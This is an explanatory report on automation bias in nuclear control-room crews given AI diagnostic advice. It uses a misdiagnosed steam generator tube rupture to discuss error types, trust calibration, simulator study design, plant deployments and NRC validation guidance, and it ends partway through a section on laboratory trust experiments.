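# Automation bias in reactor operators who receive AI advice: evidence from simulator studies

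## Reactor operators, AI advice and the meaning of automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice, or to rely on an automated system's silence, instead of checking other available information. Psychologists coined the term in the 1990s in research on aircraft cockpits. Interest in AI advice came late to nuclear power. In *AI and Operational Boundaries*, Bye (2026) recalls that three years earlier nobody mentioned AI and nuclear power together, whereas now even regulators embrace the technology. Bye works at the Halden project, an international programme in Norway that studies how people and control-room technology work together. He asks whether operators will trust an AI diagnosis even when it is wrong, and distrust it when it is right.

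Researchers study automation bias in simulators because they cannot give wrong advice to the crew of a running reactor. A full-scope simulator reproduces a plant's whole control room and the behaviour of its main systems. Utilities use them to train and examine licensed operators, whom a nuclear regulator has authorised to operate a reactor's controls. Time on these simulators is scarce, and so are licensed operators willing to spend a day in an experiment. Many researchers therefore use desktop simulators, which have a realistic plant model but only part of the controls, or microworlds, which are simplified plant simulations that students and others without a licence can learn to run quickly. Results from students should be applied to licensed crews with caution, because the crews know many more of the signs of a wrong diagnosis and have strict work habits.

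### The crew and its procedures

In a typical American crew, a supervisor who reports to the shift manager reads the procedures aloud and directs the work. One operator controls the reactor, and another controls the turbine and feedwater. A shift technical advisor, usually an engineer, separately assesses the plant's condition. Other countries divide the work differently. The advisor's second opinion protects the crew only if it is independent, and it may not be if the advisor and the supervisor read the same AI diagnosis.

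ATHEANA, a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) method for analysing human error, divides the crew's work in a disturbance into four stages: detection, assessment of the situation, planning and action. *Cognitive-Based State Diagnosis Module for Operator Decision Support in Nuclear Power Plants* (Cho and Lee, 2026) lists the errors that can occur at each stage. During detection, alarms often arrive in such numbers that operators miss a critical one or mistake a faulty sensor's reading for a real one. During assessment, the crew may confuse one cause with another. During planning, it has to choose a response while judging how long it has before the reactor shuts down, and may act too late because it overestimates that time. During action, operators can skip a step or move the wrong control.

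Operators respond to a disturbance mostly by choosing a written procedure and following it. They use abnormal operating procedures when they may still be able to control the disturbance with the reactor running. They switch to emergency operating procedures once the reactor has tripped (shut down, either automatically or by the operators) or its safety systems have started. Cho and Lee point out that a large pressurised water reactor has so many abnormal procedures that picking the right one is hard under time pressure. Emergency procedures usually depend less on the first diagnosis, since many of them guide the crew by symptoms and require it to recheck key readings. A wrong diagnosis from an AI adviser may therefore do more harm before the trip than after it, though rechecking helps little if the crew already has the AI's answer in mind.

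### A tube rupture under the wrong name

In a pressurised water reactor, water from the core flows at about 155 bar through thousands of thin tubes in each steam generator. It heats and boils the water outside the tubes, which is at less than half that pressure. If a tube breaks, radioactive water from the reactor pours into the steam side. The crew has to find the damaged steam generator, isolate it and lower the reactor's pressure until the leak stops. If the crew takes too long, the steam generator can overfill and its relief valves can release radioactive steam outdoors.

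Suppose that an AI adviser labels this event as a leak of reactor coolant into the containment, the sealed building around the reactor. The error is easy to make, because pressure and water level in the reactor's cooling system fall in both cases. Other instruments separate the two:

- Radiation readings rise on the steam lines, in the water drained from the damaged steam generator and in the gas drawn from the condenser.
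- The water level in the damaged steam generator keeps climbing after the operators cut its feedwater.
- Pressure, humidity, radiation and sump level inside the containment stay flat, where a leak into the building would drive them up.

A trained operator can check these readings in well under a minute, but some are less useful at certain points in the event. Some steam-line monitors detect nitrogen-16, an isotope that forms in the core of a running reactor and decays within seconds, so their signal fades soon after a trip. The levels in all the steam generators also swing after a trip, and the rise in one of them may take some minutes to stand out. Whether a crew should have caught the wrong label depends on what the instruments showed when the crew acted.

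### What the advice looks like

An adviser can give the crew a ranked list of diagnoses. Cho and Lee, of the Ulsan National Institute of Science and Technology in South Korea, designed a display of this kind for a commercial plant's control system. A yellow panel always shows the leading diagnosis and the number of the matching abnormal procedure, and the display always shows how well the plant's readings fit that procedure's entry conditions. The operator can call up the rival diagnoses with their confidence levels, the trends behind them, the detailed sensor checks and the time left before a trip. In the running case, the panel would show the number of the coolant-leak procedure, and the tube rupture might be second on a list that nobody has opened. A poor match with the entry conditions could still help the operator spot the error quickly. Cho and Lee cover only design and implementation,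 so their work gives no evidence on what operators would do.

A recommended procedure goes further than a diagnosis because it combines a judgement about the cause with a choice of action. Computerised procedures can go further still. The simplest only display the text on a screen. More capable ones retrieve the plant values needed for a step and check whether its condition is met, and the most automated carry out steps with or without the operator's approval. If a tube rupture were misdiagnosed as a coolant leak, such a system might propose starting or stopping pumps according to the coolant-leak procedure, and each proposal would make sense given that diagnosis.

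Bye adds alarm filtering, a form of AI advice that is easy to overlook. Operators often recognise a disturbance from the pattern of its alarms, and AI could reduce the number they see. A filter that suppressed the condenser radiation alarm as a nuisance would influence the crew without giving any visible advice.

Language models can answer an operator's questions or put a diagnosis into words. Enlit World's *New AI tool could change how nuclear plant workers solve problems* reports that engineers at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States combined generative AI with PRO-AID, an existing diagnostic tool, to present the tool's findings in a form that operators can quickly understand. The diagnosis and the wording can fail separately in such a system, since the language model can garble a correct finding or express a wrong one in fluent, persuasive prose.

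### Why a diagnosis can be wrong

Cho and Lee identify three weaknesses that limit AI diagnosis in plants. First, a model that has learned a fixed set of events must classify a new event as one of them. A tube rupture that coincides with a stuck valve, for example, may resemble a containment leak more than any rupture in the training data. Second, instruments can be faulty. If the condenser radiation monitor reads low, the model loses one of the best signs of a ruptured tube, and so does an operator who uses that monitor to check the model. Third, developers have data from few real accidents, so they train models on simulator runs, whose pressures and levels differ somewhat from those of the actual plant.

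The faulty monitor is the hardest of these cases to reconcile with the idea that a human check makes AI advice safe. The AI and the operator rely on the same instruments, so a fault can mislead both. The check works only if the operator consults readings the fault has not affected, in this case the steam generator level or the containment readings.

Bye notes that language models can hallucinate, that is, state something false as fact, whereas engineers can to some extent validate a conventional machine-learning model to give the same output for the same input. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found in the *International AI Safety Report* that leading general-purpose AI systems excelled at some difficult tasks but failed at simpler ones. An operator who has seen a model handle a hard question well may therefore expect too much of it on an easy one.

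Bye contrasts the 94 per cent accuracy that AI engineers might quote with the failure rates of around one in a million that nuclear process control requires. At 94 per cent accuracy, an adviser mislabels six disturbances in every 100. It could still have a place in a control room if the safety case relied on other systems and on the crew, but the safety case would then need evidence that crews notice the mislabelled disturbances.

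### Bias, complacency and trust

In the running case, the supervisor reads the adviser's label and opens the coolant-leak procedure even though the containment readings are flat and the level in one steam generator is climbing. This is a commission error, which means acting on a wrong recommendation although available information contradicts it. An omission error is missing a problem because the automated system did not report it. Suppose the tube leaks slowly for an hour before it breaks, and the adviser shows no abnormal state during that hour. An operator who would otherwise have checked the condenser's radiation trend, but does not because the adviser's display is clear, makes an omission error.

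Under both definitions, a crew shows automation bias only if it could have found evidence against the advice. A crew that follows a wrong AI diagnosis in the first minute, while a radiation monitor is out of service and the levels are still swinging, has made a mistake but has not necessarily shown bias. Crews also misread disturbances without an adviser, so a wrong diagnosis alone does not prove that the advice caused the error.

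Complacency means checking an automated system less often than its reliability and the stakes warrant. An operator can be complacent for years without making an error, as long as the adviser happens to be right. People can also dispute how much checking is warranted. An operator who compared every output with the raw data would save no time, and saving time is much of the reason to install an adviser. The right amount of checking depends on how often the system fails and how serious a failure would be, and estimates of a new AI adviser's failure rate may be little better than guesses.

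Trust is an operator's attitude towards the adviser, which researchers usually measure by questionnaire. Reliance is whether the operator follows, checks or rejects the advice. Trust and reliance often go together, but not always. One supervisor doubts the coolant-leak label but follows it because pressure is falling fast. Another believes the label but still looks up the containment readings because the plant's rules require it. The second supervisor is practising verification, which means looking up the plant data needed to tell whether a recommendation is right. This check would expose the error even though the supervisor trusted the label.

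Bye observes that when engineers speak of trust in an algorithm, they usually mean that it performs well, a property he would rather call trustworthiness. *Socio‐Technical Risk‐Informed AI‐Driven Automation Trustworthiness Evaluation (ST‐RATE)* (Khalid, Bui and colleagues, 2026) defines trustworthiness as the degree of confidence that a system will function as expected across its conditions of use. A user can trust a system that gives wrong answers or distrust one that is always right, and Bye calls both miscalibrated trust.

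Calibrated trust depends on the adviser's reliability in the current situation rather than its average reliability across all situations. Suppose an adviser is excellent on pump failures but poor whenever a radiation monitor has failed. An operator with well-calibrated trust would accept its advice about the pump but check the steam generator levels when the monitor is suspect. To do that, the operator has to know where the adviser is weak, and even its developers may not know this.

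### Levels of automation

Degree of automation is how much of the detecting, diagnosing, deciding and acting the system does for the operator. NUREG-0700, the NRC's guidance for reviewing control-room design, uses five levels. The right-hand column shows each level applied to the tube rupture.

| Level | Division of work | In a tube rupture |
|---|---|---|
| Manual operation | Operators do the task without automation | The crew finds the damaged steam generator and isolates it by hand |
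| Shared operation | Automation does some tasks and operators do the others | Software identifies the steam generator; the crew isolates it |
| Operation by consent | The system acts when operators direct it to, under their close supervision | The system proposes to close the valves and closes them once an operator agrees |
| Operation by exception | The system acts alone unless specified circumstances arise | The system isolates the steam generator and asks the crew only if the readings conflict |
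| Autonomous operation | The system acts alone; operators cannot normally disable it, though they may be able to start it | The system handles the whole response while the crew watches |

A highly automated system need not use AI. The reactor protection system follows fixed rules and shuts a reactor down when a reading passes a limit, without waiting for anyone's consent, whereas an AI model that only suggests a diagnosis leaves the action to the crew. Khalid and colleagues warn against confusing how much a system does alone with the kind of algorithm it uses. They report that other NRC documents reserve "autonomous" for systems that learn from data and decide for themselves when and how to act, which makes the two easy to confuse.

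AI advisers mostly fall under shared operation or operation by consent, where a person must accept a wrong label before it can lead to a valve being moved. In operation by exception, the valves may already have moved by the time the crew looks at the containment readings, so the crew has to notice and reverse a bad action rather than refuse bad advice.

### What plants use in late 2026

US nuclear plants use AI chiefly for paperwork. Nearly all of the country's 94 reactors were offered AI this year and most accepted, according to an *IEEE Spectrum* report quoted in Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026). One of the main products is NIVA, a virtual assistant from the Californian company Atomic Canyon. Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026) reports that three industry bodies helped develop and validate NIVA and that its users include Constellation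 Energy, owner of the largest US fleet. NIVA answers questions using regulatory guides, industry standards and technical reports, and a second assistant covers operating experience, according to World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet*. The *Spectrum* report says that the language models of NIVA and of Nuclearn, a competing supplier, "don't go anywhere near power plant operations".

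That is probably right about the controls, but Nuclearn's own announcements make the boundary look less firm. In July 2026 Nuclearn launched Equipment AI, which combines live sensor data with work records and operator logs to diagnose equipment faults and sort alarms, and said that several plants already used it (Nuclearn, 2026). The vendor named no plant and published no error rates. The intended users are mainly plant engineers, who have more time to check than a control-room crew. But an engineer can pass a conclusion to the control room by telephone, and the crew may not know that an AI system suggested it. Bye expects regulatory concerns to apply once such offline tools feed advice to operators in real time.

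AI advice for the operators themselves is still only planned. Nuclearn (2026) announced in August that it would build AI-assisted decision support for operators, with access to GSE Solutions' training simulators. GSE will use Nuclearn's AI to help instructors write scenarios and summarise trainees' performance.

Reports from other countries describe nothing closer to a trial with a crew. Fakti.bg's *Japan develops artificial intelligence to speed up nuclear power plant restarts*, citing the newspaper *Nikkei*, reports that the Japanese utility TEPCO has developed AI to prepare applications for restarting reactors. One earlier application ran to about 70,000 pages. *Can an AI Black Box Be Trusted to Run a Nuclear Reactor?* (Zaremba, 2026) describes the Chinese Academy of Sciences' ADANES system, presented in Shanghai in July, as a plan for AI control of reactors from design to decommissioning.

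The closest a real reactor has come to being controlled by AI is an experiment at Purdue University in Indiana. SlashGear's *The US' First Digital Nuclear Reactor Is Carrying Out 'First-Of-A-Kind Experiments'* reports that in July 2026 researchers there remotely adjusted a control device through an automated system that they could refine with an AI model. Purdue's is a small research reactor that generates no electricity, and the experiment tested remote control rather than a crew's response to advice.

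The NRC has not yet decided how it will treat plants that bring AI closer to operations. It expects to publish a new AI strategy within months, and its chief AI officer, Caroline Carusone, told a workshop in September that the agency needs to understand what a system does and how it could fail, according to FedScoop's *NRC to reformulate its AI strategy amid OCIO reorg, other changes*.

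## How a simulator study can measure automation bias

A simulator study can show whether a crew would notice that its AI adviser is failing, provided that the study also measures how crews perform without one. Stein (2026), in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, cites an experiment in which junior hospital doctors read heart tracings with help from software that the researchers had rigged to be wrong. The doctors read 48 per cent of the tracings correctly with the software and 57 per cent without it. The bad advice therefore accounts for nine percentage points of their 52 per cent error rate.

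### The same fault with and without advice

A simulator study needs three conditions to separate the adviser's effect from ordinary error. Some crews face a fault with no adviser, some with an adviser that identifies it correctly, and some with an adviser that identifies it wrongly. For the tube rupture, the advice panel would stay blank for one group, show the tube-rupture procedure to another, and show the coolant-leak procedure to the third. The size of the break, the reactor's starting power, the alarms and the staffing stay the same across all three groups. Researchers use the unaided crews' performance as a baseline for how hard the fault is, then measure how much correct advice helps and wrong advice harms.

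*Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 111 medical students that compared misleading AI explanations, correct ones and no explanation. Misleading explanations made the students' diagnoses significantly less accurate, while correct explanations brought no significant improvement over no explanation. Without the no-explanation control, the trial would have shown only that students diagnosed more accurately with correct explanations than with misleading ones, which could have been mistaken for a benefit of AI. Novice medical students are a poor stand-in for licensed operators, but a reactor study needs the same control condition.

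A crew cannot face the same rupture in all three conditions, because it would recognise the event on the second run. Researchers can give each condition its own crews, which triples the number they need. Or they can give every crew three different faults, one per condition, and rotate which fault goes with which kind of advice. Rotation needs fewer crews but requires faults of similar difficulty. In its guidance on testing new control rooms, *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model (NUREG-0711, Revision 3)* (O'Hara, Higgins and colleagues, 2012), the US NRC prefers deliberate balancing of scenarios across crews to random assignment, which controls bias well only when there are many crews.

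Real operators' runs are also hard to compare, because operators can reach a good outcome by many paths. Hughes, Reinerman-Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF)*, dealt with this by having an experimenter play the senior operator who directs the others. Their participants were formerly licensed operators who worked through an emergency procedure on a full-scope simulator and a simpler digital one. The researchers were measuring workload, and no AI advised the operators. Using an experimenter as the senior operator made the runs comparable, but in a study of AI diagnosis the experimenter would be making the decision being studied.

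### Evidence that could expose the error

An error counts as automation bias only if the crew could have caught it. The researchers therefore list beforehand the readings that distinguish the true fault from the one the AI suggests, and note when each reading becomes clear. For the tube rupture, the list might include condenser radiation, steam generator levels, containment pressure and containment sump level.

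The NRC uses a tube rupture as its example of a hard diagnosis. If the radiation monitors on the steam side have failed, operators can attribute the slight changes in pressure and level to other causes. Such a scenario tests a crew's knowledge of the plant well, but it would be a weak test of automation bias if crews could not solve it without advice either. A few pilot runs without advice would show whether they can, using crews who take no part in the main study.

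The wrong label also has to be believable. A coolant-leak label fits the falling pressure, but an operator would dismiss a turbine-fault label. If a working model exists, its recorded mistakes are the best source of wrong advice, because errors that researchers invent may be easier or harder to spot than real ones. If they are harder to spot, the study exaggerates the danger.

### Right advice first, then one failure

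A crew that gets wrong advice in its first scenario has no experience with the adviser and may check it as it would any unfamiliar tool. A study should therefore begin with several scenarios in which the advice is correct. Stein, of the Breakthrough Institute, writes mainly about AI in the review of safety documents. He describes "learned carelessness", in which people stop checking a system because it is so rarely wrong, and warns that an aid that is 95 per cent accurate may do its worst damage after users have learned that checking is usually unnecessary.

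Stein expects this habit to form over months or years of use. An experiment lasts a day or two, which leaves time for perhaps half a dozen scenarios with correct advice. A study that finds little bias after one morning therefore shows how crews treat a new adviser, but is weaker evidence of how they will treat it after years of use.

A study should give each crew very few scenarios with wrong advice. Operators who catch an adviser in a serious error usually trust it less and check it more afterwards, so a second error tests people who are already on their guard. An adviser that is wrong in two of eight scenarios is also only 75 per cent reliable, and a crew that stops listening to it is behaving sensibly. The cleanest design gives each crew one scenario with wrong advice, late in the session but at a point that varies between crews. Researchers can then add a scenario with correct advice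 to see whether the crew rejects that too.

Operators in a simulator study know that something will go wrong, which they seldom know on a real shift. The NRC warns that participants may try to work out how their performance should vary and adjust it to match. An operator who suspects a trick will check more than usual. Crews from the same plant also talk to each other, so a later crew may already have heard about a false coolant leak in the scenario. These effects make automation bias look rarer than it is. However, some operators may check less because they can't damage a real reactor. Giving every crew an identically worded briefing on how reliable the adviser is removes at least one source of variation.

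### What to record

The commission rate is the share of wrong-advice trials in which the crew acts on the wrong recommendation. Researchers need to define "acts" in advance, because the supervisor may announce a coolant leak, open the procedure for it, or go as far as changing the state of a pump. A crew that opens the wrong procedure, then abandons it when a step has them check the containment readings, has accepted the advice and then recovered. A single yes-or-no score doesn't record the recovery, which is much of what plant managers want to know about.

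People can also follow advice partway, so scorers need a category for partial reliance. Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation*, had 34 people write answers to customers' questions with the help of a language model that sometimes invented facts. Participants often kept their own correct answer and added the model's answer to the end, even where the two conflicted. Writing support answers is very different from running a reactor, but a crew might similarly isolate the steam generator on its own judgement and still work through the coolant-leak procedure to be safe.

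Researchers measure the omission rate in a different kind of trial, in which a problem develops and the adviser shows nothing. If a tube is leaking slowly, for example, they count the crews with the adviser that miss the rising condenser radiation and compare them with unaided crews, some of whom will miss it too. The rate depends a good deal on the deadline for detecting the leak, since a crew that has missed it at ten minutes may find it at fifteen.

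Readers of nuclear studies should check how each one uses the terms "omission error" and "commission error." For the NRC, an omission error is any required task that the crew did not perform, and commission errors come from actions that depart from the required tasks. Neither has to involve automation, so a validation report can list many commission errors and contain no evidence of automation bias.

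Researchers measure verification as the share of readings on the list of necessary readings that a crew checks before committing to a diagnosis. A crew that checked condenser radiation, steam generator levels and containment pressure but not the sump would score 75 per cent. Software can log which screens operators open on digital displays, but it cannot log which gauges they read on a conventional panel, where every gauge is always in view. The score also treats all readings as equally useful, so a crew that checked only the steam generator levels would score 25 per cent, even though that reading may be enough for a diagnosis.

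Researchers can measure how long a crew takes to reject wrong advice after the evidence against it becomes clear. Some crews never reject it, and leaving them out makes crews seem faster than they are. Suppose three crews reject the advice after two, three and four minutes, and a fourth still believes it when the scenario ends at 20 minutes. The average of three minutes describes only the crews that caught the error. Researchers can use statistical methods for incomplete times or report how many crews had rejected the advice by each minute. Short times are also ambiguous, because a crew that rejects advice in ten seconds may distrust everything the adviser shows.

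Eye tracking fills part of the gap that screen logs leave, because it records where an operator looks, for how long and in what order. It can show that the supervisor never looked at the containment panel, but not whether he understood the panel if he did look, since people sometimes stare at a reading without taking it in. Crew members also share information by voice. A supervisor may know the containment pressure because the reactor operator read it out, even though his eye tracker recorded no check.

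Situation awareness probes test what the operators know. In the best-known method, which the engineer Mica Endsley developed for pilots, the experimenter freezes the simulation without warning, hides the displays and asks about the state of the system. If an operator says that containment pressure is rising when it is flat, they have probably inferred the answer from the AI's coolant-leak label. An operator who correctly says that it is flat but still follows the label has seen the evidence and discounted it. A better display might correct only one of these failures. Asking about containment pressure also reminds the crew to look at it, so experimenters should ask about critical readings after the decision, although memory has begun to fade by then.

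Trust questionnaires are the easiest measure to collect and the furthest from behaviour. Stein cites cockpit simulations in which pilots shut down an engine on a false automated alert, although they had earlier said that they would not. Jian, Bisantz and Drury published the most widely used trust questionnaire in 2000. Respondents rate twelve statements about a system on a seven-point scale. Five express distrust, for example that the system is deceptive, and seven express trust, for example that it is dependable. Researchers usually reverse the scores on the distrust items and average all twelve. The average describes an attitude to the system as a whole, so an operator with well-calibrated trust, high for some faults and low for others, may get the same middling score as one who is lukewarm about everything.

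### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. Many crews face the tube rupture. Some have no AI adviser, some receive correct advice, and some have an adviser that wrongly labels the rupture as a coolant leak. Their final diagnoses are as follows.

| Advice | Tube rupture (correct) | Coolant leak | Another diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 5% | 15% |
| Tube rupture | 95% | 2% | 3% |
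| Coolant leak | 50% | 45% | 5% |

The commission rate is 45 per cent. Since 5 per cent of crews choose a coolant leak without an adviser, the advice accounts for 40 points. Accuracy falls by only 30 points, from 80 to 50 per cent, because the other ten points come from crews that would have made a different wrong diagnosis without the advice. A study should report both the 40-point figure, which measures how far the advice steers crews, and the 30-point figure, which measures how much it reduces accuracy.

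Whether the adviser helps on average depends on how often it is right. If *r* is the share of faults that it names correctly, the crews' average accuracy with the adviser is 0.95*r* + 0.50(1 − *r*). The adviser is an improvement when

0.95*r* + 0.50(1 − *r*) > 0.80,

which works out at *r* > 2/3. The same threshold follows from the gain and the loss. Right advice adds 15 points and wrong advice takes away 30, so right advice has to come more than twice as often as wrong advice.

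The break-even reliability depends heavily on how far the loss from wrong advice exceeds the gain from correct advice. Stein reports a large randomised study in which American clinicians judged written cases. Accurate AI help raised their accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 points, and systematically biased AI lowered it by 11.3 points. The same formula gives a break-even reliability of roughly 72 to 80 per cent for those figures. It might be close to 100 per cent for the students in Teng and colleagues' study, who did not gain significantly from correct explanations.

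An adviser whose accuracy is well above the threshold can still worry a safety engineer. If the adviser had the 94 per cent accuracy that Bye has AI engineers claim, the crews' average accuracy in the example would rise from 80 to about 92 per cent, so they would misdiagnose about eight disturbances in 100 instead of 20. But they would misdiagnose three of the six disturbances that the adviser mislabels, compared with about one without advice. The higher average is not very reassuring if those six include the dangerous ones.

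### Why agreement does not show bias

In the example, 95 per cent of crews agree with correct advice, but 80 per cent would have reached the same diagnosis without it, so most of the agreement is not due to the advice. A plant that logged only how often its operators accepted recommendations could not distinguish crews that defer to the software from crews that read the instruments and reach the same answers themselves.

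Crews can agree with an adviser as often as it is right and still accept much of its wrong advice. Suppose the adviser is right 90 per cent of the time, and crews accept 95 per cent of its correct advice and 45 per cent of its wrong advice. They then agree with it in 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.45 × 0.10 of cases, which is also 90 per cent. Someone who compared only these two figures might wrongly conclude that the crews' trust was perfectly calibrated.

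Ashktorab and colleagues list several measures that researchers use to define reliance more carefully, including the accuracy of decisions after right or wrong advice and the ratio of following to not following wrong advice. They also cite a two-part measure by Schemmer and colleagues, called appropriateness of reliance, in which each person decides alone, then sees the advice and decides again. The first part is the share of initially wrong people who switch to right advice, and the second is the share of initially right people who keep their decision despite wrong advice. An operator who ignores all advice scores 100% on the second part and zero on the first.

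If participants record a decision before the advice appears, researchers can see which of them the advice misled. Stein reports that across clinical studies of this kind, people abandoned a correct answer for an incorrect one in 6 to 11 per cent of cases. But asking for a decision first also changes behaviour. Ashktorab and colleagues describe it as one of the techniques that Buçinca and colleagues used to make people rely less on bad AI advice, and it worked better than explanations did. Such a study may therefore understate the bias in a control room where the advice is already on the screen before the supervisor makes a decision.

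Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, point out that calibrated trust and appropriate reliance are different concepts, yet researchers measure them in largely the same way. Typically they vary how trustworthy the AI is and count how often people follow it. A study that infers trust from reliance cannot show that trust caused the reliance, or identify a supervisor who follows advice he doubts. A sound remedy is to measure trust by questionnaire and reliance by observation, and to report any mismatch.

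Benk and Sokol also object that calibration presupposes somebody who knows the right answer. This is a bigger problem for studies of legal or financial advice than for simulator studies, where the instructor has inserted the fault and knows what it is. But the objection still applies to some control-room choices, such as whether to trip the reactor now or wait two minutes for a clearer reading, which may have no agreed answer. Researchers who score the adviser as "right" on such a choice are measuring its agreement with their own experts.

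### How little a few crews can prove

Suppose that eight licensed crews receive the false coolant-leak label and none of them follows it. If the true rate at which crews follow such advice is *p*, the chance that all eight reject it is (1 − *p*)⁸. That chance is 5 per cent when *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/8), or about 0.31, which is the one-sided 95 per cent upper bound. The result therefore does not rule out that nearly a third of all crews would follow the advice. If one of the eight crews does follow it, the bound rises to about 47 per cent.

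Bringing the bound below 10 per cent would take 29 crews without a failure, and bringing it below 5 per cent would take 59. Few simulator programmes could find that many. Counting operators individually would not help, because the operators in a crew share a diagnosis. Giving the same crews more trials with wrong advice helps less than it seems to, because they are on guard after the first one.

Small numbers also limit positive findings. If three of eight crews choose a coolant leak after wrong advice and none of eight unaided crews does, chance alone would put all three in the advised group one time in ten. A study would need around 20 crews in each condition to have a good chance of detecting even the huge effect in the invented example, 45 per cent against 5. Researchers with only eight per condition should also treat the crews' recorded discussions as evidence. A transcript in which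 the supervisor says "the system has it as a leak, go with that" may be better evidence of automation bias than the percentage of crews that chose the leak.

### Joint activity testing

AI advice can be right or wrong to different degrees. When a tube has ruptured, an adviser might give that diagnosis 90 per cent confidence, or 55 per cent with a coolant leak close behind, or 5 per cent. Joint activity testing measures how people perform across that whole range, from strong AI performance through mediocre to misleading. According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods lead this work, which their laboratory at the university started in 2020. The testers choose cases that challenge the people, the algorithm or both, and report the results separately for each level of AI performance, because an overall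 average would let many small gains hide a rare disaster.

Their largest study had 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses assess ten past intensive-care cases each. Everyone saw vital signs and laboratory results. Depending on the experimental condition, they also saw an AI prediction of how likely the patient was to need emergency care, AI annotations pointing to relevant data, both, or neither. They then rated their concern for the patient on a scale up to ten. Participants performed well if they reported high concern for patients who were heading for an emergency and low concern for the rest.

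*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) reports that participants did 53 to 67 per cent better than without AI when its predictions were most correct, and 96 to 120 per cent worse when they were most misleading. These percentages are relative to how well participants distinguished stable patients from those in danger without AI. A loss of 100 per cent means they no longer distinguished the two groups, and a larger loss means they worried more about the stable patients than about those in danger.

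Adding annotations to the predictions made no significant difference, even though the annotations highlighted data that could contradict the prediction. Rayo told the university that the prediction, shown as a solid red bar, overwhelmed everything else. The follow-up analysis suggested that participants could not reliably tell when the software was wrong, not that they had stopped trying or knowingly left the decision to it.

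The break-even calculation depends on how accurate unaided crews are on the cases that the adviser gets wrong. The algorithm did badly on some cases that the participants found easy without it, and its misleading predictions made their judgements on those cases worse. The invented example assumed that unaided crews are 80 per cent accurate whether or not the adviser would have been right. If they were 95 per cent accurate on the faults that the adviser mislabels, wrong advice would lower their accuracy by 45 points instead of 30, and the adviser would have to be right 75 per cent of the time to break even.

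The nursing figures should not be applied directly to reactors. Nearly all the participants were students, and each rated cases alone on a screen, with no crew to object and no procedure that required them to recheck the instruments. Ten cases also gave them little time to develop or lose trust in the AI, so the study measures how a prominent prediction sways people more than it measures the effect of long experience with the AI. The method's developers, who also advocate it, concede that it is slow and expensive. The cost would be higher with reactor crews, because each added level of AI performance requires more scenarios from people who are already scarce.

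### What US validation guidance asks for

A company that wants NRC approval for a new control room has to show that operators can run the plant safely from it. The last stage is integrated system validation, in which crews work through demanding scenarios on a simulator. NUREG-0711 sets out what NRC staff should look for, and its chapter on validation does not call for trials in which crews receive wrong advice.

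The NRC asks applicants to include in their tests failed sensors, the loss of alarms and displays, the loss of computer-based procedures, and situations in which people must monitor an automatic system important to safety. It also asks for situations designed to create human errors, so that the test shows whether the crew can recover. An applicant could properly meet that last request with a false diagnosis from an AI adviser, and a reviewer could suggest one, but neither has to. A crew can generally see that a display has gone blank, whereas a confident diagnosis of the wrong accident looks just like a correct one. The NRC has also sponsored research on how degraded displays and digital controls affect operators, and has put the resulting advice into NUREG-0700.

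Much of the NRC's other guidance would suit a study of automation bias well. The NRC wants participants who resemble the plant's staff, for example licensed operators rather than trainers or engineers, and it rules out choosing crews for their skill. It warns against filling the test with textbook accidents or scenarios that can only end well. It wants crews trained until their performance is stable, but not on the test scenarios. It also wants measures of plant performance, operators' tasks, situation awareness and workload, with pass/fail criteria for some of them set beforehand.

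The chapter's list of measures omits trust in an adviser and the share of evidence that a crew checks before accepting a recommendation. A control room with an AI adviser could therefore pass validation using only scenarios in which the adviser was right.

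## Theory and laboratory experiments on accepting wrong advice

Since the early 1990s, psychologists have run experiments, mostly with students, on why people accept wrong automated advice. Some psychologists attribute it to the operator's trust in the system, others to tasks competing for the operator's attention. The remedy depends on the explanation. A supervisor who trusts the coolant-leak label too much needs better information about the AI's mistakes, while one who is too busy to check the containment readings needs fewer other tasks.

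### Trust and self-confidence

The most widely used theory of trust in automation comes from a 2004 review by John Lee and Katrina See. They define trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. In their account, operators base their trust on how well the system has performed, how it works and what its designers meant it to do. Trust then influences how much operators rely on the system but does not fully determine it.

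For Lee and See, appropriate trust depends on resolution and specificity as well as a correct average level. Resolution is how much trust changes when the system's capability changes. An operator who trusts a 70 per cent reliable adviser almost as much as a 99 per cent reliable one has poor resolution. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular function of the system, or to its state at a particular moment. An operator with highly specific trust might accept advice about a pump but not about a leak.

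Overtrust in automation leads to misuse, which Parasuraman and Riley (1997) defined as overreliance that results in poor monitoring or biased decisions. Distrust leads to disuse, the neglect of automation that would have helped. Parasuraman and Riley also warned that trust, workload and risk affect each other, and that people differ so much that it is hard to predict who will use an automated system.

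*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) describes an earlier experiment, from 1992, in which Lee and Neville Moray used a simulated pasteurisation plant. Participants controlled two pumps and a heater, and could run each automatically or by hand. They completed ten training trials and 50 experimental trials over three days, and rated their trust on a ten-point scale after each trial. On trials 26 and 40 a pump failed to respond accurately. Trust rose slowly while the pump worked and fell steeply after each fault. Lee and Moray could model each rating from the previous rating, the plant's output and whether a fault had occurred, so a fault continued to lower trust after the pump had recovered.

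In a second paper, in 1994, Lee and Moray compared trust with self-confidence. People tended to use the automatic controller when they trusted it more than themselves, and manual control when they trusted themselves more. If so, a supervisor who doubts the adviser may still follow it if he doubts his own diagnosis more, which is plausible for a tube rupture with failed radiation monitors. Wrong advice differs from a faulty pump, though, because the pump's fault showed up in the plant's output, whereas a wrong diagnosis may look right for some time after the crew has acted on it.

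### How trust moves after right and wrong advice

In an experiment by Yang and colleagues, 75 participants looked at a series of pictures and then, in 40 trials, tried to identify which of two pictures they had seen. In each trial they chose a picture, saw an automated aid's recommendation, chose again and learned whether their final choice was right. After each trial, they rated their trust in the aid on a scale converted to 0–100. The aid was right 70, 80 or 90 per cent of the time, depending on the group.

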